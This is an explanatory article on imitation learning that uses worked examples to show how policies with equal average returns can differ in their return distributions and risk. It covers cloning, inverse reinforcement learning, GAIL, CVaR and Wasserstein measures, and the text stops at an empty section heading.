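# Mean matching and full-distribution matching in imitation learning: what is lost when only expected returns agree

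## Background: imitation learning, returns and their distributions

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert at work to train a program, the learner, to behave like the expert. The expert is usually a person, such as a driver or the operator of a robot arm, but it can also be an existing control program. Engineers use imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: a hand-written objective is hard to get right, a machine may exploit flaws in the objective, and learning by trial and error in the real world can be costly or unsafe. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN among the earliest successes. In this Carnegie Mellon University project of the 1980s, a small neural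 network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

Most imitation learning methods aim for a learner whose average return is as high as the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object that an average leaves out the expert's attitude to risk, which often matters most when the demonstrators are investors or drivers acting under uncertainty.

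### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a) that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if, in every state, it gives one action probability 1, and stochastic otherwise.

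Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states visited and actions taken. Its probability is the product of the chances along the way:

P(trajectory) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, except when γ = 1 and the return is the plain sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward signal to train a policy by trial and error to maximize expected return.

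One of Lazzati and Metelli's proofs uses a three-step process that can be described as a taxi driver's day. The day starts at a depot. Wherever the driver chooses to wait for customers, the morning is busy or quiet with probability 1/2 each, and the driver earns 1 if it is busy and 0 if it is quiet. In the afternoon the driver either works and earns 1 or stops and earns 0. There is no discounting, so the return is the day's total earnings.

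The expert in this example has a target return of 1. She works in the afternoon only after a quiet morning, so her return is exactly 1 every day. The learner tosses a fair coin to decide whether to work each afternoon, regardless of how busy the morning was. Its return is 0 with probability 1/4 (a quiet morning and no work), 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability 1/4. Both have an average return of 1. The expert could earn more by working every afternoon, but the learner's task is to copy her.

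### Describing a return distribution

The return is random because chance affects what happens during an episode, and the return distribution gives the probability of each value it can take. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) builds a theory of decisions on this distribution instead of the expected value.

The cumulative distribution function, F(z) = P(Z ≤ z), gives the probability of a return no higher than z. For the learner, it is 0 below z = 0 and jumps to 1/4 at 0, to 3/4 at 1 and to 1 at 2. For the expert, it jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 1. The quantile function F⁻¹(v) is the smallest z for which F(z) is at least v. The learner's quantiles are 0 for v up to 1/4, then 1 up to 3/4, then 2, while the expert's are 1 throughout. Averaging the quantile function over all v from 0 to 1 gives the expected return.

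Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The expert's variance is 0 and the learner's is 1/2. Variance has a drawback as a measure of risk, because the learner's good returns of 2 count as much as its bad returns of 0.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. At level α it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR at level α = (1/α) × the integral of F⁻¹(v) from v = 0 to v = α

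*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) dates the modern form of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) to the early 2000s and lists its other names as average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and expected tail loss. Texts that define it for costs average the highest outcomes, because higher costs are worse.

Discrete outcomes need some care, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows. For the learner's worst half of days, the quantile at 1/2 is 1. The average over that half includes the whole quarter of days at 0 and only enough of the days at 1 to fill the half, which gives (1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1) ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. Averaging all outcomes no higher than 1 would wrongly give 2/3, because those outcomes make up three quarters of the days.

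| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Possible returns | always 1 | 0, 1 or 2 (probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) |
| Expected return | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 1/2 |
| Quantile at v = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantile at v = 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 1 | 1/2 |

### Where the spread comes from

A return can vary because the environment, the policy or the reward is random. In the taxi example, the environment makes the morning random. The expert's afternoon rule cancels this randomness, while the learner's coin flip adds randomness from its policy.

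Random rewards are less familiar. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a robot handling fragile or deformable objects, where uncertain contact makes the same action in the same state earn different rewards on different attempts. Its other example is dopamine, a brain chemical that acts as a reward-related teaching signal in animals and varies considerably between trials. Suppose an afternoon's work now pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of a certain 1. If the expert follows her old rule, her return is 0 on a quarter of her days, 1 on half and 2 on a quarter. The coin-tossing learner had exactly this return distribution when pay was certain, so a return distribution alone does not show where its spread came from.

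All three kinds of randomness persist even with perfect knowledge of the process. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explicitly distinguishes the randomness intrinsic to the interaction of agent and environment, which the return distribution describes, from a modeller's uncertainty about the environment, which shrinks with more data.

### Policies with and without memory

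The learner's coin toss is a Markovian policy because the choice depends only on the current state and the time step. The expert's rule is history-dependent because her afternoon choice depends on what happened in the morning. No Markovian policy can reproduce her returns. If a driver stops with probability q every afternoon regardless of the morning, the return is 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability (1 − q)/2, so half the days miss the target whatever the value of q.

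Whether a policy counts as Markovian depends on what the state contains. If the afternoon state had included the morning's takings, the expert's rule would have needed no memory. Recorded states often omit such information. Lazzati and Metelli note that robotics researchers had already traced history-dependence in human demonstrations to partial observability, where the record lacks information relevant to the task. They add attitude to risk as a separate cause, since a person who cares about the day's total has reason to keep track of it.

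### Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Imitation methods fall into two main classes, a division that Osa and colleagues drew in 2018 and that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still uses. One class, behavioural cloning, copies the expert's actions using supervised learning, in which a program fits a mapping from inputs to known correct outputs. Here the inputs are the states in the demonstrations and the outputs are the expert's actions. An engineer collects these state-action pairs, chooses a family of policies (such as neural networks) and a loss that measures disagreement with the expert, and adjusts the policy until the loss is small. A common loss for stochastic policies is the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, which is low when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions.

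Suppose a cloning program is trained on the taxi driver's record, but its inputs for each afternoon leave out the morning. She stops half the time and works half the time, so the policy that minimises the loss chooses each with probability one half. More data would not change this. If the inputs include the morning, the same program recovers her rule. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the cloning loss for robots with the history in place of the single state.

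Cloning has another, better-known weakness, called covariate shift. A small error takes the learner into a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where it makes a larger error, and so on until it reaches states the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard remedy, DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the states it reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data. Covariate shift can ruin the average return as well as the rest of the distribution. The taxi learner has a different problem, because its average return matches the expert's and it never enters an unfamiliar state.

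Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that the expert seems to pursue, then computes a policy that does well under it. The inference assumes that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for that reward. According to Osa and colleagues, the choice between IRL and learning a direct mapping to actions should depend on which describes the behaviour more compactly. A direct mapping is often enough, but where behaviour involves long-range planning, a reward may be the shorter description and may also transfer better. They cite a four-legged robot that learned from demonstrations how to value different kinds of terrain and could then plan its footsteps on unfamiliar ground.

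IRL usually explains behaviour as the pursuit of a high expected return, which makes the taxi driver hard to explain. She sometimes stops and sometimes works in what the model treats as the same state. If both choices are optimal there, they must have the same expected return under the inferred reward. Any mixture of stopping and working is then optimal too, so the explanation omits the connection between morning and afternoon, which was her whole strategy.

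### Three meanings of "distribution matching"

Papers on imitation use the phrase "distribution matching" for three different goals, and the taxi example separates them.

One goal is to match state-action frequencies, so that the learner visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. Together these frequencies form the occupancy measure, which determines the expected return under any reward that adds up over steps. Lazzati and Metelli say most existing imitation algorithms pursue this goal. The coin-tossing learner can match the expert's frequencies exactly, since half its mornings are busy, it works half its afternoons, and it can wait for customers wherever the expert does. It then differs from the expert only in how its steps are combined.

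Matching whole trajectories is much stricter, because every complete sequence of states and actions must be as likely under the learner as under the expert. If we ignore where the expert waits, she has two kinds of day, busy-then-stop and quiet-then-work, each with probability 1/2. The learner has four kinds, each with probability 1/4.

Return matching requires only that the learner's total reward have the same distribution as the expert's. Suppose a second learner follows the expert's afternoon rule but waits for customers at the station every morning, while the expert waits at the airport. Its trajectories and state-action frequencies differ from hers, yet its return is 1 every day, as hers is. So neither frequency matching nor return matching implies the other. Trajectory matching implies both, provided that expert and learner face the same rewards.

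In Osa and colleagues' terms, the return is one feature of a trajectory. Mean matching compares the expected value of that feature, and return matching compares its whole distribution. Both comparisons depend on the chosen reward. Under a different reward that gave 1 for afternoon work and 0 for morning work, the expert and the coin-tossing learner would have identical return distributions, with 0 and 1 equally likely. From here on, "distribution matching" means matching return distributions unless stated otherwise.

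When a learner's expected return equals the expert's, how can their return distributions still differ, and when does the difference matter? Which criteria detect and correct it, and how many demonstrations and how much memory and computation do they require?

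## What matching average returns guarantees

The simplest form of mean matching assumes that the engineer knows the expert's reward function r. The task is to find a policy π that minimizes |J_r(expert) − J_r(π)|, where J_r(π) is the expected return of π under r. In the taxi example, mornings earn 1/2 on average, so any learner that works half its afternoons makes this difference zero, whether it tosses a coin or works only after busy mornings. Mean matching is more useful when the reward is unknown, because an engineer who knew the reward and cared only about the average could use reinforcement learning to look for a policy that earns more than the expert.

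### Every reward in a class

Without knowing r, an engineer can still ask for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward that seems possible:

minimise over π: the maximum, over all r in the class, of |J_r(expert) − J_r(π)|

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this practical for one class of rewards. Their example is highway driving, where most people could list what matters (collisions, lane position, distance to other cars) but not the exact weights. They describe each state by a list φ(s) of k such features, each between 0 and 1, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s), with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

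μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because expectations are linear, J_r(π) = w · μ(π). The weights are unknown, but anyone can estimate the expert's μ by averaging over the demonstrations. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

and this holds for all permitted weights at once. The engineer never needs to find out which weights the expert had in mind.

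The algorithm repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below ε. Abbeel and Ng then combine the policies into a single learner, which picks one at random before each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

Their theorem also shows that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the learner's expected return to fall at most ε short of the expert's with probability 1 − δ. With k = 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 48,000. This worst-case number grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. If the features can only approximate the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error in any state.

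If the engineer also knows that every feature is desirable, so that no weight is negative, the learner can sometimes beat the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) drop the absolute value and maximise the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any single feature. Copying the expert gives a lead of zero on every feature, so the best achievable value is never negative, and it can be large when the expert performs poorly.

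### Choosing among the policies that match

Feature matching leaves a great deal open. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature expectations, and that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Their way out is to choose, among all distributions over paths with the right feature expectations, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the constraint allows. Where actions have certain outcomes, this gives

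P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path, θ is the vector of reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and probability rises exponentially with reward. To find θ, the program maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The gradient is simply the expert's average feature counts minus the model's, so at the optimum the two agree and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

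Ziebart and colleagues tested this on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by features such as road type and speed, then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held out of training. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time and 77.7% for the best competing model. The lead over that model is small but statistically significant.

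Maximizing entropy resolves the ambiguity without using any further information about the expert. For the taxi driver who works only after quiet mornings, it selects the coin-tossing learner, because the averages do not require any link between morning and afternoon.

### From features to occupancy measures

Hand-picked features limit the class of rewards. The largest class of step-by-step rewards contains every function r(s, a), which amounts to having one feature for each state-action pair. The feature expectations then become the occupancy measure:

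ρ(s, a) = the sum over t of γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return adds up γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · r(s, a) over all times, states and actions. Summing over time first leaves

J_r(π) = the sum over s and a of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every additive reward. If rewards are random, their means take the place of r(s, a). The converse holds too. A reward of 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 elsewhere has an expected return equal to the occupancy of that pair, so policies that agree on all average returns must agree on all occupancies. Near misses are also easy to price. A taxi learner that works 60% of its afternoons instead of 50%, and otherwise matches the expert's frequencies, can differ from her in expected return by at most 0.1 under any reward between 0 and 1.

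Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that inverse reinforcement learning over this large class is occupancy matching in another form. They work with costs; in terms of rewards their objective reads

maximise over r, minimise over π: J_r(expert) − J_r(π) − H(π) − ψ(r)

The difference J_r(expert) − J_r(π) is how much higher the expert's expected return is than the policy's under the reward r. The outer maximisation finds a reward that makes this difference large, and the inner minimisation finds the policy that does best under that reward. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which favours policies that choose actions more randomly and, as in Ziebart and colleagues' method, singles out one solution. ψ(r) is a penalty on rewards that prevents overfitting to a small dataset.

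Ho and Ermon prove that, without the penalty, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred reward then gives each state-action pair a value (a Lagrange multiplier) that pushes the learner's frequency for that pair towards the expert's. This version is useless in a large environment because a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs, and matching the data exactly would forbid the learner from ever visiting them.

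*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) therefore uses a penalty that trains two neural networks against each other. A classifier learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy learns by reinforcement to produce pairs that the classifier classifies as the expert's. With an ideal classifier, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still starts from this objective in its work on imitation among several interacting agents.

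On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning on the true costs, which makes them easier to match than a person whose choices may depend on the past.

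### When equal averages imply equal distributions

The best argument for mean matching starts from a fact about occupancy measures. Not every table of numbers can be one, because visits have to balance. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from other states and from itself. Syed and colleagues prove that any non-negative table with this property is the occupancy measure of a Markovian policy, and that simple division recovers the policy:

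π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / (the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′)

No other Markovian policy has the same occupancy measure, except that policies may differ in states they never visit.

If the expert and learner are both Markovian and their occupancy measures agree exactly, their action probabilities agree in every state that either of them reaches. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both, so each trajectory has the same probability under both policies. Anything computed from a trajectory therefore has the same distribution too, including the return under any reward. The variance of the return, its CVaR at every level and the chance of a crash also match. When both policies are Markovian, then, matching the mean under all rewards loses nothing, and a separate criterion for risk would be redundant.

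If the occupancy measure pools all time steps, the argument does not cover policies that depend on the time step. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, consider a process with a single state, in which one action continues the episode and the other ends it. Without discounting, a policy that always continues three times and then stops has the same occupancy measure as a policy that stops with probability 1/4 at each step, with three continuations for every stop. Yet only the first policy always produces episodes of the same length. Lazzati and Metelli define occupancy separately for each step, which extends the argument to policies that change over the episode.

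The argument fails if the policy depends on anything else in the past. Laroche and colleagues prove that under mild conditions every policy, however long its memory, has a Markovian twin with the same occupancy measure, and the division formula gives this twin. If the policy is already Markovian, the twin is the policy itself. The taxi driver's twin is the coin-tosser. The twin can produce every trajectory that the original can, but it may add others, such as a busy morning followed by an afternoon's work. Because of this theorem, researchers who care about expected returns feel free to search only among Markovian policies, but replacing the expert with its twin can lose the expert's attitude to risk.

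In practice, a match is never exact, so it matters how errors add up. Suppose that both policies are Markovian and that, at each of H steps, the probabilities they give to any set of state-action pairs differ by at most ε. The probability of any event over whole trajectories then differs by at most 2Hε. For a task of 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2, which is somewhat useful for an event that happens in half of all episodes but useless for one that happens once in a thousand.

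### Cloning as trajectory matching

Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s), avoids this dependence on the length of the task. In the classical analysis, the return gap could grow with the product of the learner's error rate per step, the number of steps and the range of possible returns, because of covariate shift. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this analysis is too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss.

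The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of the terms log π(a | s) plus terms for the environment, and the policy cannot affect the latter. To minimise the loss is therefore to choose the policy under which the demonstrated trajectories, taken whole, are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and standard results say how fast it converges. Let P be the expert's distribution over trajectories and Q the learner's. Foster and colleagues measure the gap by the squared Hellinger distance,

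D² = the sum over trajectories of (√P − √Q)²

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. If the engineer picks the policy from a finite class Π that contains the expert, then after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The task length does not appear explicitly, but |Π| can grow with it if the class allows a separate rule for every time step.

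Foster and colleagues show that if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's expected return falls short by at most 4D² times the range of returns. They avoid the old build-up of errors by considering whether the expert and learner disagree anywhere in an episode. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever one is acting, and it doesn't matter that the learner trained only on the expert's states. With a stochastic expert, the shortfall generally shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as episodes became longer.

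For present purposes the bound on D² matters more than the bound on returns, because it covers every event. Sort trajectories into those in which some event happens and those in which it does not. Sorting cannot increase the Hellinger distance, so the event's probability p under the expert and q under the learner satisfy

|√p − √q| ≤ D

With a class of a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, D² is at most 0.0034 and D is at most 0.058. If the expert never crashes, the learner crashes in at most 0.34% of episodes. If the expert crashes once in a thousand episodes, the learner's rate is at most 0.8%, eight times the expert's. Guaranteeing that the learner at most doubles the expert's rate would take about 196,000 demonstrations, of which roughly 196 would contain a crash. So the guarantee from close trajectory distributions extends to rare disasters and to rewards that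 nobody has written down, but an absolute error too small to notice in the average can still be a large multiple of a small risk.

The result also assumes that the policy class contains the expert. The taxi driver's choices depend on history, so no class of Markovian policies contains her. Adding the history to the policy's inputs fixes this, but it also enlarges the class, which increases the number of demonstrations needed.

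### Experts who make mistakes

A learner that matches the expert's trajectory distribution also matches her slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who at each step follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. Foster and colleagues' theorem still applies, but the cloned policy approaches the noisy expert. Average performance may suffer little if slips are rare and mostly harmless, but the worst outcomes may consist largely of episodes in which a slip did serious harm, and a faithful copy reproduces those episodes.

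An engineer who knows both η and the noise distribution could try to subtract the noise by looking for the policy whose noisy version best fits the data. Sriraman and colleagues show that the error relative to the clean expert can then be about (1 − η)^(−H) times the error relative to the noisy one, where H is the number of steps. With slips at 5% of steps and a task of 100 steps, this factor is about 170. It is the inverse of the chance that an episode contains no slips. In the worst case, no method that relies only on recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth of this kind.

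If the learner queries the noisy expert during training, as in DAgger, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task. Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small language models to copy a teacher that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. They corrupted each token of the teacher's output with probability 0.2 until the first error, and corrupted the output completely after that. Models trained by cloning learned nothing, even with over a million samples from the teacher, and neither did models trained with existing methods that query the teacher online. Models trained with their online method, which corrects for the noise, reached perfect accuracy.

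When no noise was added to the teacher, cloning learned the addition task fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. On school mathematics problems, it fell well behind the online methods even without added noise. The student model for those problems had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, so it may not have been able to reproduce the teacher with any parameter setting.

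## What policies with equal average returns can still differ in

A learner can have the same average return as the expert while doing worse in some outcomes and better in others. Comparing their averages gives only the net of these losses and gains, while comparing their quantile functions shows the size of each.

### Excess and shortfall

Let F_E⁻¹ be the expert's quantile function and F_L⁻¹ the learner's. The excess is the total amount by which the learner's quantiles lie above the expert's, and the shortfall is the total amount by which they lie below:

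excess = the integral of max(F_L⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v), 0) from v = 0 to v = 1

shortfall = the integral of max(F_E⁻¹(v) − F_L⁻¹(v), 0) from v = 0 to v = 1

Excess and shortfall both compare outcomes of the same rank, so the learner's worst 5% is compared with the expert's worst 5%. They do not compare what the two policies earn on the same day. If two people bet the same amount on opposite sides of a fair coin, one wins whenever the other loses, but their return distributions are identical, so excess and shortfall are both zero.

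Write g(v) = F_E⁻¹(v) − F_L⁻¹(v) for the expert's lead at v. Positive leads make up the shortfall and negative leads make up the excess, so shortfall minus excess is the integral of g. Because the integral of a quantile function is the mean,

shortfall − excess = expert's mean − learner's mean

*Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) uses this identity to replace one of the two areas with a difference in means, which is easier to compute.

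Adding excess and shortfall counts every lead as positive, which gives the integral of |g|. This is the Wasserstein distance W. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, write it in two equivalent ways, as the area between the quantile functions and as the area between the cumulative distribution functions. So

shortfall + excess = W

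Wu and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds for each part separately. On a plot of both cumulative distribution functions, with returns on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, the excess is the area between the curves where the learner's lies below the expert's. This area can be computed by adding up differences in probability over vertical strips or differences in quantiles over horizontal strips.

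If d is the expert's mean minus the learner's, the two identities together give

shortfall = (W + d)/2 and excess = (W − d)/2

Mean matching makes the difference in average return, d, zero. Excess and shortfall are then equal, but mean matching does not limit their sum, W. For example, if an expert always gets a return of 50 and a learner gets 0 or 100 with equal probability, both average 50, but excess and shortfall are 25 each, so W is 50.

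If the taxi learner stops each afternoon with probability q, its shortfall is q/2 and its excess is (1 − q)/2. These add up to 1/2 for every q, which is how Lazzati and Metelli prove that no Markovian learner in this process comes closer to the expert than 0.5. Mean matching requires the shortfall and excess to be equal, which happens when the learner tosses a coin every afternoon and each is 1/4. A learner that works every afternoon has no shortfall, but it fails mean matching because it earns 1.5 on average.

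### Example 1: a rare disaster

Suppose the expert always gets a return of 10, while the learner gets 11 with probability 0.95 and −9 with probability 0.05. The learner's mean is also 10, since 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 9 = 10. At quantile levels v up to 0.05, the learner's return is 19 below the expert's, a shortfall of 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. At all higher levels it is 1 above, an excess of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the shortfall and the excess, 1.9.

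The learner beats the expert in 95% of episodes and has a disaster in the other 5%, so a short test can make it look like the better policy. A test of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of including no disasters, in which case the learner's measured average is 11. It takes 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

The table also includes two other learners with the same mean, excess and shortfall. One has a rare large gain instead of a rare large loss, and the other has an even chance of a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

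| | Expert | Rare disaster | Rare windfall | Even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | always 10 | 11 (95%) or −9 (5%) | 9 (95%) or 29 (5%) | 8.1 or 11.9 (50% each) |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Excess over the expert | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shortfall against the expert | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wasserstein distance from the expert | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.36 | 4.36 | 1.9 |
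| Average of the worst 5% | 10 | −9 | 9 | 8.1 |

The same shortfall can be concentrated in a few episodes or spread over many. Losing 19 in one episode out of twenty and losing 1 in nineteen out of twenty both give a shortfall of 0.95. The shortfall does limit how far the learner's CVaR can fall below the expert's. CVaR at level α averages the quantiles below α, so the gap is at most shortfall/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the learner that loses 19 in one episode out of twenty reaches it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the CVaR gap in either direction is at most W/α. When the means are equal, the shortfall is half of W, so the bound can be halved to W/(2α).

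### Example 2: identical frequencies

In the second example, the expert and learner agree on many averages. An episode has two steps, and at each step the policy chooses between actions with rewards 0 and 1. The expert tosses a fair coin at the start and uses the result to choose one action for both steps. The learner is Markovian and tosses a fair coin separately at each step.

Both policies take each action with probability 1/2 at each step, so their occupancy measures agree, and so do their expected returns under every additive reward. But the expert's return is 0 or 2, with probability 1/2 each, while the learner's is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Between v = 1/4 and v = 3/4 the learner's quantile is 1, while the expert's is 0 up to v = 1/2 and 2 after it. This gives an excess of 1/4 and then a shortfall of 1/4, which add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, as in the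 taxi example.

This time the learner's return varies less than the expert's. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the expert wanted. If she needed a total of 2 to pay a debt, she would succeed half the time and the learner only a quarter of the time.

The variance of a two-step return shows what the occupancy measure leaves out:

variance of the return = variance of step 1 + variance of step 2 + 2 × covariance of the steps

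The covariance is positive if high rewards tend to come together and negative if a high reward tends to follow a low one. Occupancy at each step determines the first two terms, which are 1/4 each in both this example and the taxi example, but not the covariance. The covariance is 1/4 for the expert who repeats her action, −1/4 for the taxi driver who works only after a quiet morning, and 0 for a learner that tosses a coin regardless of what happened earlier. The variances of the total are therefore 1, 0 and 1/2.

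The gap grows with the length of the task. Over 100 steps, an expert who repeats her first action gets a return of 0 or 100, while the learner usually gets between 40 and 60. The Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is about 46, although both policies still choose each action equally often at every step.

### When mean matching loses information

Example 1 depends on a narrow class of rewards. Suppose the expert takes a safe action that gives a reward of 10, and the learner takes a risky action that gives 11 or −9, with a mean of 10. A reward of 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one would distinguish the two policies, as would comparing their occupancy measures. When an engineer matches a list of features, the learner can still differ from the expert in anything those features don't capture. A driving program can match the expert's average speed and lane position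 and still crash more often if collisions are not among the features.

A larger class of rewards does not help if the expert uses memory, as Example 2 shows. People often use memory because they react to what they have already gained. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. If an expert who behaves this way arrives at the choice with €1,000 or nothing equally often, and the gamble succeeds half the time, she never ends up with nothing. The matching Markovian policy cannot take past earnings into account, so it gambles half the time whatever it has earned and ends up with nothing in one episode out of eight. Both earn €562.50 on average.

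In the model behind this example, the expert maximizes the expected utility U(z) of the total return z. If U is linear, only the average return matters and a Markovian policy is enough. If U is curved, the value of a further €50 usually depends on the running total, so the best action does too. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note an exception: with an exponential utility, the expert needs no record of past rewards. With U(z) = −exp(−cz), for example, past gains multiply the utility of every option by the same factor and leave their order unchanged, so an expert who dislikes risk can still be Markovian.

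For other experts, memory can make a large difference. One of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proofs uses a process like the taxi driver's day, except that the driver can also go home at the start and earn nothing. If the total must have zero variance, a driver who remembers the morning can earn 1 every day, but a Markovian driver has to go home and earns 0.

Approximately matching the mean can also lose information about rare failures, even if both policies are Markovian. Suppose the expert always gets a return of 10, and the learner does too, except in one episode out of 10,000, when it gets −990. The means differ by 0.1, or 1% of the expert's return, which many engineers would accept. There is about a 90% chance that a thousand test episodes would not include the failure. If the learner also gained 0.1 in each ordinary episode, the means would almost agree, but the failure would be just as bad.

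When rewards are random, matching means also leaves the spread of the inferred reward undetermined, as Wu and colleagues point out. Pooling demonstrations from different people has the same effect as the expert's single coin toss in Example 2 if one person always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Laroche and colleagues extend their theorem to such pools, but the pool's Markovian counterpart may switch between the two actions within an episode, which neither person did.

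### When it loses nothing

If two Markovian policies have the same occupancy measure at each step, they also have the same distribution of returns. To show how much this depends on the expert, Lazzati and Metelli cloned experts in 50 randomly generated processes with two states, two actions and five steps. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the expert's returns and the clone's. With Markovian experts, the average distance fell from 0.085 after 20 demonstrations to 0.003 after 10,000. With experts who used memory, it fell from 0.099 to 0.072 after 300 demonstrations, but only to 0.068 after 10,000. The remaining error came from the clone's lack of memory.

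Equal means are also enough if the return can take only two values. Suppose a robot gets 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Its expected return is its success rate, which determines the whole distribution. Comparing success rates therefore loses no information about the return, although a return of 0 does not distinguish a dropped cup from an injured bystander. Equal means are enough, too, if the environment, the rewards and both policies are deterministic, because each policy then has only one possible return, which is its mean.

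Whatever the policies, a learner with the same mean return as the expert but a different return distribution must have lower returns than the expert at some quantiles. If its quantiles never fell below the expert's, the shortfall would be zero. By the identities, equal means would then make the excess zero too, so the two distributions would be the same.

Losing information about the spread may also do no harm. A company making thousands of small, independent deliveries a day may care only about the average cost, because good and bad deliveries largely cancel out. This reasoning fails if one bad delivery can cost more than the rest can earn, or if many go wrong together.

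### Why adding the variance does not settle the matter

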